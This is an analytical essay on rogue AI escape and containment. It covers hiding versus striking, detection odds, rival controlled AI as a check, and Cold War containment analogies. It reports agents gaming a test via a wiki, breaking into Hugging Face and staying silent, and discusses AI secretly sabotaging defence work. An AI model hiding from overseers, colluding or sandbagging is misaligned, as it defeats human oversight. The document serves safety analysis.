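All this assumes an AI that calculates well. One commenter on the post expects AI systems to vary, with some breaking out early even when that is a mistake and others waiting too long. Another replies that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably behave quite rationally. Both could be right about AI systems of different ability. If AI systems do vary in this way, the first to act will tend to be those that most overrate their chances, so their failure would be poor evidence that no careful ones were waiting.

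Another comment argues that an AI would have options besides attacking and waiting. An AI that is weaker than the rest of the world combined could trade with people, seek legal rights or argue openly for its values, and its arguments might outlast it. These options are riskier for an AI in hiding, because most of them would require it to reveal itself. But an AI that expected to lose a fight might reasonably prefer to negotiate.

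### Hiding, improving and gathering resources

Turchin argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that an escaped AI that lies low would fall further behind. It has to hide, improve itself, and gather money, allies, computing power and robots, and each task interferes with the others. Large training runs and growing resources would both make it easier to spot, and gathering resources would also distract it from improving itself. But if it doesn't improve, it has no advantage over other AI systems. It could alternate between the tasks, but it would then take longer than an AI with open access to computing power. Turchin compares a rogue AI to a startup that also has to hide its owners and its final goals.

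One commenter in the thread argued that secret training runs aren't difficult, since outsiders know no details of the runs at SSI or Thinking Machines, two AI startups. Someone answered that the startups' data centre suppliers presumably know who their customers are. This answer seems mostly right, because the startups hide only their methods, while an escaped AI would also have to hide its existence. However, a careless supplier might not check who its customer is.

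*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* takes nearly the opposite view to Turchin's. It argues that once self-improving AI has spread, whoever attacks first will probably win, by hiding while its intelligence and offensive abilities grow exponentially. The disagreement depends on how much hardware an AI needs to improve itself. If an AI could become much more capable by rewriting its own software on a few machines, it would lose little by hiding. If it needs training runs like those of the leading companies, Turchin is right, because a small rogue population would take years to repeat one.

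Turchin thinks a rogue AI's main competitor would be an AI that never escapes. This AI would pretend to be completely aligned and make a pact with the power-hungry owner of a large AI company. The company would then pay for the AI's hardware and improve the AI, which would have to hide only its motives. It could be retrained, a risk an escaped AI avoids, but a search for escaped copies would not find it.

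### What the stories assume

The four stories of AI escape that Ånestrand compared make very different assumptions about the things that decide whether hiding pays:

| Story | Do people notice the escape? | Computing power | Action in the physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | No | A copy keeps improving at the company that built it | Advanced robots, plus criminal groups and cults that it manipulates |
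| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Yes, the company announces it | Probably too little, so it makes demands of the US president | People it persuades or threatens |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* | No | A billion hijacked devices | Advanced robots, then nanomachines |
| *AI and Leviathan* | Yes | Probably too little to improve quickly | Little described |

The AI defeats humanity in both stories where its escape goes unnoticed. But in those stories it also has easy access to computing power, so it avoids the conflict Turchin describes. Such stories illustrate what follows from their assumptions, and are not evidence about what a real AI would do.

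Even the same fictional AI can make opposite choices in different scenarios. Agent-4, the AI that its makers plan to replace in one ending of *AI 2027*, is smart enough to be a serious threat. Ånestrand leaned towards having it escape and lie low, to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips while it built a successor. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant from AI Futures Project, the group behind the original scenario, explores an Agent-4 that does not "go down without a fight". Each choice makes sense in its own setting, because an AI that expects its makers to replace it within weeks gains nothing by waiting unless it has a copy somewhere they can't reach.

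### An exercise in Washington

David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, took part in a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. In the game, an AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss, and the players responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging all the servers.

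They still judged that they had lost. The lockdown took a few months to complete, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find some way to expand its power. (They had also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with it.)

An exercise can't show that a hidden superintelligence would win. The players judged an opponent whose abilities were set by the scenario, and they didn't play out its return. It's also unclear how much such an AI could do on a few computers, especially just after the world had switched off most of the hardware it would need.

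The delay is more believable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI lab. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. OpenAI's 11-day delay in July 2026 is further evidence, and it involved only one company and no international agreement.

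In Krueger's exercise, an AI with several copies could expand and hide at the same time. One copy could act openly while another stayed quiet, and people who defeated the first might believe the danger was over. Krueger writes elsewhere that if a rogue AI is already loose, people can't prevent it from improving itself or taking over unless they track down or contain every copy.

### Why quiet is weak evidence

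How reassuring a quiet year should be depends on how likely people were to notice a hidden AI. Suppose that after an incident, investigators think there is a 10% chance that a copy is still hiding somewhere. A year then passes without any sign of one:

| Chance per month of finding a hidden copy | Chance that a copy exists, after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 0.15% |

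With a thorough search, a quiet year nearly settles the matter. With a poor one, it changes almost nothing.

Apparent quiet may only mean that nobody has recognized what AI agents are doing, as a discovery in the summer of 2026 shows. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used a dormant but public German programming wiki to trade answers on a timed test. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that they left more than 15,000 edits and that nobody noticed until late August. According to the timeline in Willison, however, a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June but cleaned them up as spam, nearly three months before anyone understood what they were.

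More cases turned up as soon as people looked. Within hours of the Reuters report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing other sites that an AI agent had helped find. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Fortune (2026) reported that the list kept growing as more researchers joined the search. Most finds were small, and many remain unconfirmed.

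These agents were probably running on OpenAI's machines rather than independently on the wiki, and they posted where anyone could read what they wrote. They should have been much easier to find than an AI that was trying to hide, but for about two months no one reported them because no one was looking.

### What would tell them apart

The most useful thing to know is whether the weights ever left the developer's machines, because if they didn't, no copy of that AI can be running elsewhere. In comments on OpenAI's July incident, Krueger argues that people should demand a demonstration, with very high confidence, that the weights didn't leave, rather than accept that it seems unlikely they did. Krueger also asks whether the logs are complete, whether anyone or anything could have tampered with them, and how far to trust an investigation that relies heavily on AI. For an open-weight model, even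 perfect logs at the developer couldn't rule out copies elsewhere, since anyone may already have one.

Records of who is using large numbers of chips could reveal an AI that was growing or training a successor, but they would be much less useful for finding one that stayed small. Investigators could also test their search methods by having colleagues hide harmless stand-in programs and counting how many they found. This would give them a measured figure for the first column of the table above, although a capable AI might hide better than the stand-ins.

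Silence during a crisis can be stronger evidence that an escaped AI is gone than silence in ordinary months. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving its best tools for something bigger. An AI waiting for a crisis would likewise be silent in ordinary months, so investigators couldn't distinguish it from one that no longer existed until a good opportunity arose. If a hidden AI had an even chance of acting in each major crisis, three crises without a sign of it would cut the investigators' estimate of the probability that it still exists from 10% to about 1.4%. But those three crises would be very weak evidence against an AI that was prepared to wait for a fourth.

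## Controlled rival AI systems as a check

An escaped AI would face other AI systems as well as humans. Companies and governments would still own most of the world's chips and have AI systems of their own, some at least as capable as the escaped one. Those systems could search for the rogue AI, repair the flaws it exploits, and earn money and do research faster than it can. If all this worked, even a very capable rogue AI would stay a minor player, because its opponents would be just as capable and have far more resources.

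### Copying the rogue AI's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known version of this idea. It assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much. "Stealing" a strategy here means copying it. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, because people haven't settled what they want in the long run.

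Christiano borrows an argument from Jessica Taylor about a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. If the humans are divided into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI, then all 100 players are in identical positions and each should end up with 1% of the total on average. Humans would then keep 99% on average, and they might do better if the groups joined forces against the AI.

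The argument is about averages, though. If the winner takes everything, the AI's average of 1% is a 1% chance of taking over the world. If 50 separate escapes each have that chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 39%.

Resources decide the contest only if the AI can't suddenly change how much they are worth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described how the type of growth affects a lead. If every AI's resources grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. Suppose each side grows at a rate proportional to the square of its resources, and one starts with twice as much as the other. The leader will have three times as much as its rival when it has doubled its resources, and six times as much when it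 has grown fivefold. Faster-than-exponential growth would therefore help defenders who start with most of the resources and pool them.

Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. A rogue AI that started with 1% of the world's computing power and made such a discovery would roughly match everyone else combined, and could use the added power to find further improvements first.

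### Strategies that people can't copy

Christiano discusses several ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that people may not know how to make AI systems that serve them, in which case they can't copy a strategy that needs a very clever AI. Humans are also fragile. An AI could threaten to make the planet uninhabitable, and people couldn't make an equivalent threat against software. Christiano's answer is that friendly AI could, in the worst case, store people's minds digitally until the conflict was over. That would require technology nobody has, and Krueger thinks the idea sounds dodgy.

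People also spend much of what they have on living well now, while an AI might save everything for later. Christiano expects this to give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, replies that humanity could still lose much of the future's value through a one-time advantage. Christiano adds there that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they think it's a good idea at the time.

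A rogue AI that only wants to survive can hide, and its opponents gain nothing by copying this strategy. They have to find it, which may be much harder than hiding. The strategy-stealing argument is therefore a reason to think a small rogue AI wouldn't dominate the world, but it doesn't show whether anyone could get rid of it.

For rival AI systems to keep a localized loss of control from spreading, several things have to be true:

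- People really do control the rivals.
- The rivals neither share the rogue AI's flaw nor take its side.
- Attack is not much easier than defence.
- Their operators let them act in time.
- People can use them without handing over power to them.

### Whether anyone controls the rivals

In a localized loss of control, other institutions by definition still control their AI systems, but in a real emergency they would have to work out whether that was true. The companies best placed to supply AI systems for defense include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organizations in 2026. Those companies could still switch their models off, which is enough to count as control, but relying on the same models to fight another AI would require much more trust.

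In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion of an essay by Buterin, Kokotajlo (2025) argues that trustworthy AI would probably arrive too late. Making an AI trustworthy takes extra work, which Kokotajlo expects to delay a company by more than three months. Kokotajlo fears that the defenders' AI would lose if it were six months behind, perhaps to an unforeseen strategy. A six-month delay seems fine to Tom Davidson, another participant, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

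A six-month lag matters more when AI progress is faster. If AI ability doubles every three months, a system six months behind has a quarter of the leader's ability. If ability doubles every year, that system has about 70% of the leader's ability, and extra chips could plausibly make up the difference.

Kokotajlo's objection concerns an AI whose developer still trusts it and keeps improving it. An AI that has escaped with only its weights is in a weaker position, since it can't easily train a successor. A trustworthy model that is six months behind on the day of the escape should catch up in about six months, provided the rogue AI doesn't win first. So the objection applies most strongly to an AI that never leaves the leading company.

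A company that suspected its AI was misaligned might still be unable to prove it. Kokotajlo expects that a misaligned AI could run many impressive defence projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Davidson suggests asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and comparing them with a list from human experts, so that a glaring omission would look suspicious. Kokotajlo replies that the experts would disagree about what was missing, much as people today disagree about whether OpenAI is doing enough to prevent concentrations of power. That seems right for subtle omissions, but the AI has to do poor work on the projects its developers most want to succeed, and each failure gives them another chance to notice.

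### Shared flaws and shared interests

AI systems from rival companies may not be independent defenders. Abram Demski, commenting on Buterin's essay, points out that even hundreds of AI companies would train their models with similar methods and data. Those models could therefore fail together, though this is less of a risk than with many copies of one model.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that monitor financial networks for trouble. If they share an underlying model, they share a blind spot, and adding more of them doesn't remove it. By the standard statistical formula, if the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of r, averaging N monitors is only as good as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.2, 100 monitors are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000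 to just under 5. A second monitor built on a different model can therefore help more than hundreds of extra copies. The paper recommends using a variety of monitoring systems.

Rivals with different flaws might still cooperate with the rogue AI. Lukas Finnveden argues in the same forum discussion that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggests that one of them might do better by siding with humans. If three AI systems split everything equally, each would get a third, but desperate humans might offer 80% to one that defeated the other two. Someone else objects that humans couldn't enforce such a deal, or even check that it was genuine, and Finnveden doubts that humanity would credibly offer so much.

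These arguments concern superintelligence. At lower levels of ability, people would still own the chips, so they could offer an AI something it needed and withdraw it later. There is a little evidence from July 2026, and it isn't encouraging. Agents running on two different OpenAI models worked together on the attack, and none of the hundreds that knew about it warned a human. But the agents worked for the same company and had the same test to pass, so they lost nothing by cooperating. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model from one company would help an escaped model from another, against its own operator's instructions.

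### Attack and defence

People usually argue that attackers have the advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI could complete an attack in minutes, before human defenders respond. Many organizations also struggle with even basic security, according to the paper, and better defensive tools won't help those that never install them.

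Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, expects cybersecurity to favour defenders in the end. A superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws if only attackers had it, but if everyone has one, developers can run it on their own code and fix what it finds before release. Buterin expects bugs to persist in unimportant software and wherever it is hard to specify what the program should do. Neither exception covers whether an attacker can take over the systems that keep people alive. Buterin admits that his forecast is more optimistic than the mainstream view among very smart people in cybersecurity.

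Similarity between models helps defenders when they patch software, even though it is a weakness in monitoring. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, and its developer uses an AI to find and fix 45 of them. A rogue AI running the same model may find nothing new, because it would tend to miss the same five. A stronger rogue AI might find all five, so patching works best against models that defenders also have.

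Controlled AI systems have already begun to serve as a check on a small scale. After the July incident, OpenAI used its models to search for more flaws in Artifactory, the repository software its agents had exploited, and reported what they found to the vendor.

Buterin's broader complaint about *AI 2027* is that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. In the scenario's darker ending, the AI kills most people with biological weapons. Buterin replies that better ventilation might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut the reproduction number by a factor of 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually has an R0 of 12 to 18, so the measures would be just about enough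 to stop it spreading. Buterin doesn't claim that humans would escape such an attack unharmed, but an AI that already held a powerful position might not attack if it thought the attack could partly fail.

These defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run their own physical security without taking orders from the leading AI, that AI must be unable to hack them all at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. To help meet the third condition, Buterin proposes giving people AI assistants loyal to them alone. These assistants would help people analyse the leading AI's attempts to persuade them, despite being slightly less capable than it.

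Critics doubt that people would build any of this in time. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. Kokotajlo agreed that making potential victims hard to hurt is better than hunting down attackers, but said this is sometimes impractical. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

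Bengio and colleagues warn that AI built to counter AI threats may also speed up offensive abilities, and that the effect on the balance between attack and defence is hard to predict. For example, an AI that finds flaws for a software company will find them equally well for a thief who steals the AI.

Rival AI systems can work as a check even if defence is harder than attack. If defence takes ten times as much effort as attack, defenders with 99 times the rogue AI's resources still have more than enough. They lose this advantage if the rogue AI can concentrate on one target while their resources are spread across thousands of separate organizations. Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he wants several groups to stay close to the leader.

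### How Hugging Face used AI in July

Hugging Face's response to OpenAI's agents is the best real example of AI helping to defeat escaped AI. Hugging Face already used language models to pick out real threats from its daily security alerts, and links between several alerts exposed the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

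Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with leading models through commercial services. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials in-house.

*Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026) explains that the safeguards exist because attackers have tricked models into helping them by pretending to do defensive work. At the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and GPT-5.6 Sol had protections meant to block such work. But OpenAI had turned those protections off for the agents in its test. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction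 that happened*, calls the resulting imbalance infuriating because the victim couldn't use OpenAI's models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

The attackers probably had the better model as well. Most of them ran on an unreleased system that OpenAI describes as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can differ widely in their ability to find and exploit flaws. When the ExploitGym test was published in May 2026, Anthropic's restricted-access Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while each of the other models solved fewer than 15. A defender who could use only a model from that last group would be badly outmatched.

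Yet Hugging Face won without equal AI, which is good evidence that defenders don't always need it. The company knew its own systems and could rebuild any machine and cancel any credential. But the agents weren't trying hard to stay, and many had already stopped. The company also still needed people to respond. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

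OpenAI has added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders more access to its models' cybersecurity skills. Such programmes fix the problem only for organizations that join before they need help. Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house, though it says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

The gap between unreleased and public models could help or hinder containment. Developers can use a stronger unreleased model against a public or open-weight model that goes rogue, but nobody has a stronger model to use if the strongest one escapes. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its internal model and barred researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it also made the company's most capable system unavailable to defenders.

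### Using AI without handing over power

RAND, an American research organization, has looked at what a government could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, compares three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone:

- **Nuclear explosions in space** could damage electronics on the ground. It might take about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the Earth's land, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike.
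- **An internet shutdown** would have to deal with more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. It would contain the AI at best.
- **AI tools** could compete with the rogue AI for computing power, as in the "digital vermin" proposal, or hunt it down.

Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work, but calls them highly speculative. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread to the machines running the rogue AI and delete the rogue. It would need to break into computers, outwit an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two may be incompatible, because an AI without the rogue's independence might be unable to keep up with it. The hunter's one big advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever chips it could find.

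Extra computing power can make up for supervision that makes a controlled AI less effective per chip, but it can't speed up a chain of decisions that each need a human's approval. A controlled AI that was only a tenth as effective per chip as a rogue AI would still be nearly ten times as strong overall if it had 99 times as many chips. But if the rogue AI takes 30 seconds per step and the controlled AI has to wait 30 minutes for permission at each one, a 20-step operation takes the rogue AI ten minutes and the controlled AI ten hours. A person could approve the whole plan in advance, but would then be relying on the controlled AI's judgement whenever the plan went wrong.

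Wei Dai raised the same difficulty with strategy-stealing. An AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, so it may lose to an AI that nobody controls. Christiano replied that people needn't give detailed orders. They could ask an AI to gain influence on their behalf and make sure they stay in control of it. This might remove the handicap, but the AI would then decide how to gain the influence, and its users would rely on it to give the influence back.

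Gruetzemacher agrees that a hunter/killer AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Vermeer proposed using such tools to contain a rogue AI, but Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for eliminating one that people have already contained. A hunter can't immediately cut the rogue AI off from power, networks and chips, but people who control the infrastructure can. However, a hunter can't travel over networks that the authorities have shut down, so the authorities might have to reopen the networks section by section or carry the hunter from site to site.

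Neither author expects AI countermeasures to be enough. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread globally, and puts more weight on prevention and on plans that governments agree on in advance.

### Switching off the defenders

In Krueger's exercise in Washington, the players shut down AI everywhere, including the systems that might have competed with the AI in hiding. To use those systems as a check, the players would have had to keep them running just after one AI had shown that its makers couldn't control it. Krueger suspects the systems would also have needed a good deal of freedom. People who let their AI systems follow only simple orders, such as an order to shoot a particular robot, may lose to an opponent that runs its whole campaign at superhuman speed.

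As a rough example, suppose a rogue AI secretly has 0.01% of the world's AI chips, and governments switch off 99.9% of the rest. The rogue AI's share of the chips still running rises from 0.01% to about 9%. It is no stronger in absolute terms and has fewer machines to steal, but it faces far less opposition.

The better choice depends on how far people trust the remaining systems. Suppose a hidden AI has a 20% chance of eventually winning if its rivals are off and a 5% chance if they are on, but the rivals may themselves turn out to be beyond control:

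| Chance that the rivals are beyond control | Overall chance of disaster with rivals on | With rivals off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 16% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 29% | 20% |

Nobody could estimate these figures well during a crisis. The loss of control that made defending AI systems necessary would also make them harder to trust, especially if they came from the same developer as the AI that was out of control or had similar training.

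A partial shutdown avoids the worst drawbacks of both options. Governments could switch off the rogue AI's model and its close relatives, and keep unrelated models running on machines they could isolate. Hugging Face's defence partly resembled this, since GLM-5.2 came from a different company and ran on Hugging Face's own hardware. Governments could also use older models with long records of safe use, though these would be less capable. A partial shutdown would be difficult if most of the world relied on one or two model families, because switching them off would leave few models for defence and might seriously damage hospitals, banks and other services.

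Krueger also asks whether people would have to keep building more powerful AI indefinitely in case a rogue AI was hiding somewhere. They would if it could improve as fast as the leading companies' models. If it had only the weights it escaped with and a few stolen machines, defenders would only need to stay ahead of one slowly improving AI, which they could do without racing one another. But nobody can prove that a hidden AI doesn't exist, or measure how fast it is improving, so any company that wanted to keep racing could always cite the possibility as a reason.

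## Cold War containment as a model for living with a bounded rogue AI

For more than forty years, the United States and its allies lived alongside the Soviet Union, a hostile power they couldn't remove without a ruinous war. They tried to keep it from expanding and waited for it to change, a policy they called containment. The Cold War is probably the best-known case of a dangerous opponent staying within limits for decades, so it is a natural model for a rogue AI that people can hold back but not eliminate.

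### Kennan's idea

The reasoning came from George Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow. In *George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'* (Kennan, 1946), he told Washington that the Soviet leaders didn't believe in lasting peace with the United States, so no agreement would end their hostility. He added that they avoided unnecessary risks and usually withdrew when they met strong resistance, so an opponent who had enough force and was clearly ready to use it would rarely have to.

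The next year, *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947), a magazine article signed "X", compared Soviet policy to a stream that fills every nook it can reach but stops at a barrier it can't move. Soviet ideology taught that capitalism would eventually fall, so the leaders had no deadline and could accept a retreat. Kennan recommended a "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment", which would meet Soviet pressure with counter-force wherever it appeared. He also advised making demands in a way that let Moscow comply without humiliation.

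Kennan's case for containment also relied on weaknesses inside the Soviet Union. He asked what would happen there if the West contained Soviet power for ten to fifteen years. He saw an exhausted population, a lopsided economy and a ruling party that had handed over power only once, at the cost of millions of lives. He thought that blocking Soviet expansion would add to these strains until they led to either the break-up or the "mellowing of Soviet power".

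### From political pressure to rearmament

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and soon afterwards the Communists won control of mainland China. President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of planning at the State Department, led work on the resulting secret report, NSC 68. The book *NSC-68* (Nitze and Drew, 1994) reprints the report with Nitze's recollections.

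NSC 68 kept Kennan's aims but emphasized military power far more. It called containment without superior strength "no more than a policy of bluff". The American economy was about four times the size of the Soviet one ($250 billion against $65 billion in 1949), but the Soviet economy was already operating near capacity, and the Soviet Union was using nearly twice as much steel for military purposes. Nitze thought the military budget would have to triple, to about $40 billion a year. Truman hesitated until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, then approved the report's conclusions that September.

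The steel figures apply quite directly to AI. If a rogue AI has 1% of the world's AI chips and uses all of them to expand, it uses about as many chips as opponents who have the other 99% but devote only 1% of them to stopping it.

Nitze and Drew also record how hard it was to judge the opponent. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet military had 175 combat-ready divisions, but only a third turned out to be at full strength. Kennan and another Soviet specialist, Chip Bohlen, thought early drafts exaggerated the Soviet Union's wish to expand, and Nitze's revisions never satisfied them.

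Kennan came to regret how he had written the article. According to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, he meant mainly economic and political pressure in selected places, and wished he had been clearer about the geographic limits. Carpenter reports in *Excerpt from "American Diplomacy"* that Kennan admitted the writing "was at best ambiguous". David Krugler concludes in the introduction to *The Long Telegram* that NSC 68 had militarized containment by 1950.

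Anyone trying to contain an AI would face the same choice between guarding a few important places and guarding everything. Protecting only chip factories, large data centres and the weights of the strongest models would cost much less, but it assumes that small losses elsewhere stay small. The West could lose a minor ally without losing the Cold War, but an AI might need only one unguarded server to start spreading again.

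### What made it hold

*George Kennan and the Long Telegram*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls containment the strategy that "won the Cold War". The forum post *Lessons from the Cold War* repeats another common explanation, that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could still destroy the other after being struck first.

Fear of destruction helps explain why the two sides never fought each other directly, but not why the Soviet Union dissolved. Soviet weakness at home explains that better, although the end came much later than Kennan expected. Stalin's successors took over after his death in 1953 without the collapse Kennan had thought possible, and the Soviet Union lasted until 1991.

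Several circumstances helped containment work. The Soviet Union had borders, a capital and an army that others could watch, and its leaders had cities and a state to lose. The American and Soviet governments kept embassies in each other's capitals throughout, and they set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Neither side could win a war without unacceptable losses. Delay also benefited the West, which had the bigger economy and changed its leaders without upheaval.

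### A firm, a sector and a country

A rogue AI would meet these conditions to very different degrees, depending on where it was:

| What containment relied on | AI inside one firm | AI inside one sector | AI directing one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known opponent with territory | Yes, until the weights leave | Partly, as it runs on many firms' machines | Yes |
| Something it fears to lose | Its hardware | Its hold on services people need | Land, industry, chips and trade |
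| Channels of communication | The firm's staff | None ready-made | Embassies and summits |
| Rough balance of power | No, outsiders are far stronger | Yes, if cutting it off would hurt everyone | Possibly |
| Time on the outsiders' side | Probably | Only if they can build a replacement | Depends on chips and software |

Outsiders would rarely need a policy of containment against an AI inside a single firm. Kennan's policy made sense because removing the Soviet government would have meant war, but people can usually remove an AI from one company by cutting the power. If the AI's weights get out before they do, outsiders no longer know where to apply the pressure that containment requires.

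A rogue AI that controls a whole sector is harder to contain. Suppose it controls the systems that most banks use for payments. Switching it off would stop wages and food deliveries, and the payment systems are hard to seal off because the rest of the economy uses them. Counter-force would mean refusing the AI new connections while building a second payment system and moving customers to it. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control and gradually escalating measures for adversarial ones. The escalation resembles Kennan's counter-force, but Gruetzemacher treats containment as a step toward neutralizing the AI, while Kennan expected to keep containing the Soviet Union until it changed.

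The Cold War comparison works best for a country whose government has lost control of its AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes one such case, in which AI systems win a civil war in a state with weak institutions. Neighbours would know where the AI was based, and could station troops on the border and restrict trade. NSC 68 listed limits on exporting militarily important goods to the Soviet bloc among America's economic tools. The obvious equivalent now is limiting exports of advanced chips.

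A chip embargo may not strengthen the outsiders' position over time. If a fifth of the country's remaining chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would have about 11% left after ten years. But it could make up for the losses if its software became 25% more efficient each year, and AI software has often improved faster than that.

The country's people might matter more. NSC 68 described the Kremlin's relationship with its own population, which rested on fear, as its greatest weakness. It also cited Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow under Tito. An AI that needed millions of workers would have a similar weakness, at least until it had enough robots to replace them.

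The countries where an AI loss of control seems most likely are not the ones where it would be most dangerous. A weak state with few chips and little industry would be fairly easy to contain. A country with its own leading AI companies and chip factories would be closer in strength to the Soviet Union, or stronger. Kennan ended his telegram by warning that the greatest danger was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping". Governments that handed their own decisions to AI to keep up with such a country would risk literally becoming like it.

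### What a rogue AI lacks

A contained country could still have copies of its AI abroad. Kennan described something a little similar in foreign Communist parties, where a hidden core took direction from Moscow. But a single copy of an AI's weights is enough to run the AI again on other hardware, and no foreign party had anything comparable from which to rebuild the Soviet state.

The pace could also be very different. Truman's government took eight months from ordering the review that produced NSC 68 to approving its conclusions, and then planned a build-up over several years. An AI whose abilities doubled every three months would have become more than six times as capable in those eight months.

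There is also little reason to expect a rogue AI to mellow. Kennan's prediction was about people, who get tired, grow old and disagree about who should lead next. An AI's copies don't age, and Bostrom argues that agents try to keep their goals unchanged, which suggests that an AI would resist mellowing. It might still have a succession problem, because if it trains a more capable successor, it may be no better than people are at making sure the successor shares its goals. But the successor could just as easily be more hostile.

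Deterrence also requires something to punish. *Lessons from the Cold War* suggests making AI depend on humans to survive, for instance by designing data centres that need human workers. If humanity vanished, the AI would then stop working too, without anyone having to retaliate. According to the post, a capable AI might get around such arrangements. Even if it couldn't, its need for workers would only give it a reason not to exterminate people, and it could still rule them.

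### Deterring states from building it

Most writers who apply Cold War strategy to AI address problems other than living with a bounded rogue AI. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) draws on Kennan to propose controlling how AI technology spreads through society, with measures such as licensing and safety audits. He says this is not containment in the geopolitical sense. NonZero Newsletter calls for a change in American foreign policy as large as the one Kennan started, but towards engagement with China.

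The most influential proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is about rival states. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every state would know this, none should try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* explains that MAIM is one part of a strategy that also includes keeping advanced chips and other AI capabilities from spreading and preventing rivals from reaching superintelligence first.

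Critics doubt that MAIM would keep the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence would slow AI development but not stop it permanently, and that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, states could enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

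MAIM could make a localized loss of control less likely by discouraging the race that might cause one, but it would be much less useful afterwards. A threat works on a government that can order its engineers to stop, and that order would be ineffective once the government had lost control of its AI. Other states could still attack the data centres, but they would be using force against the AI, and whether they could deter it would depend on its goals.

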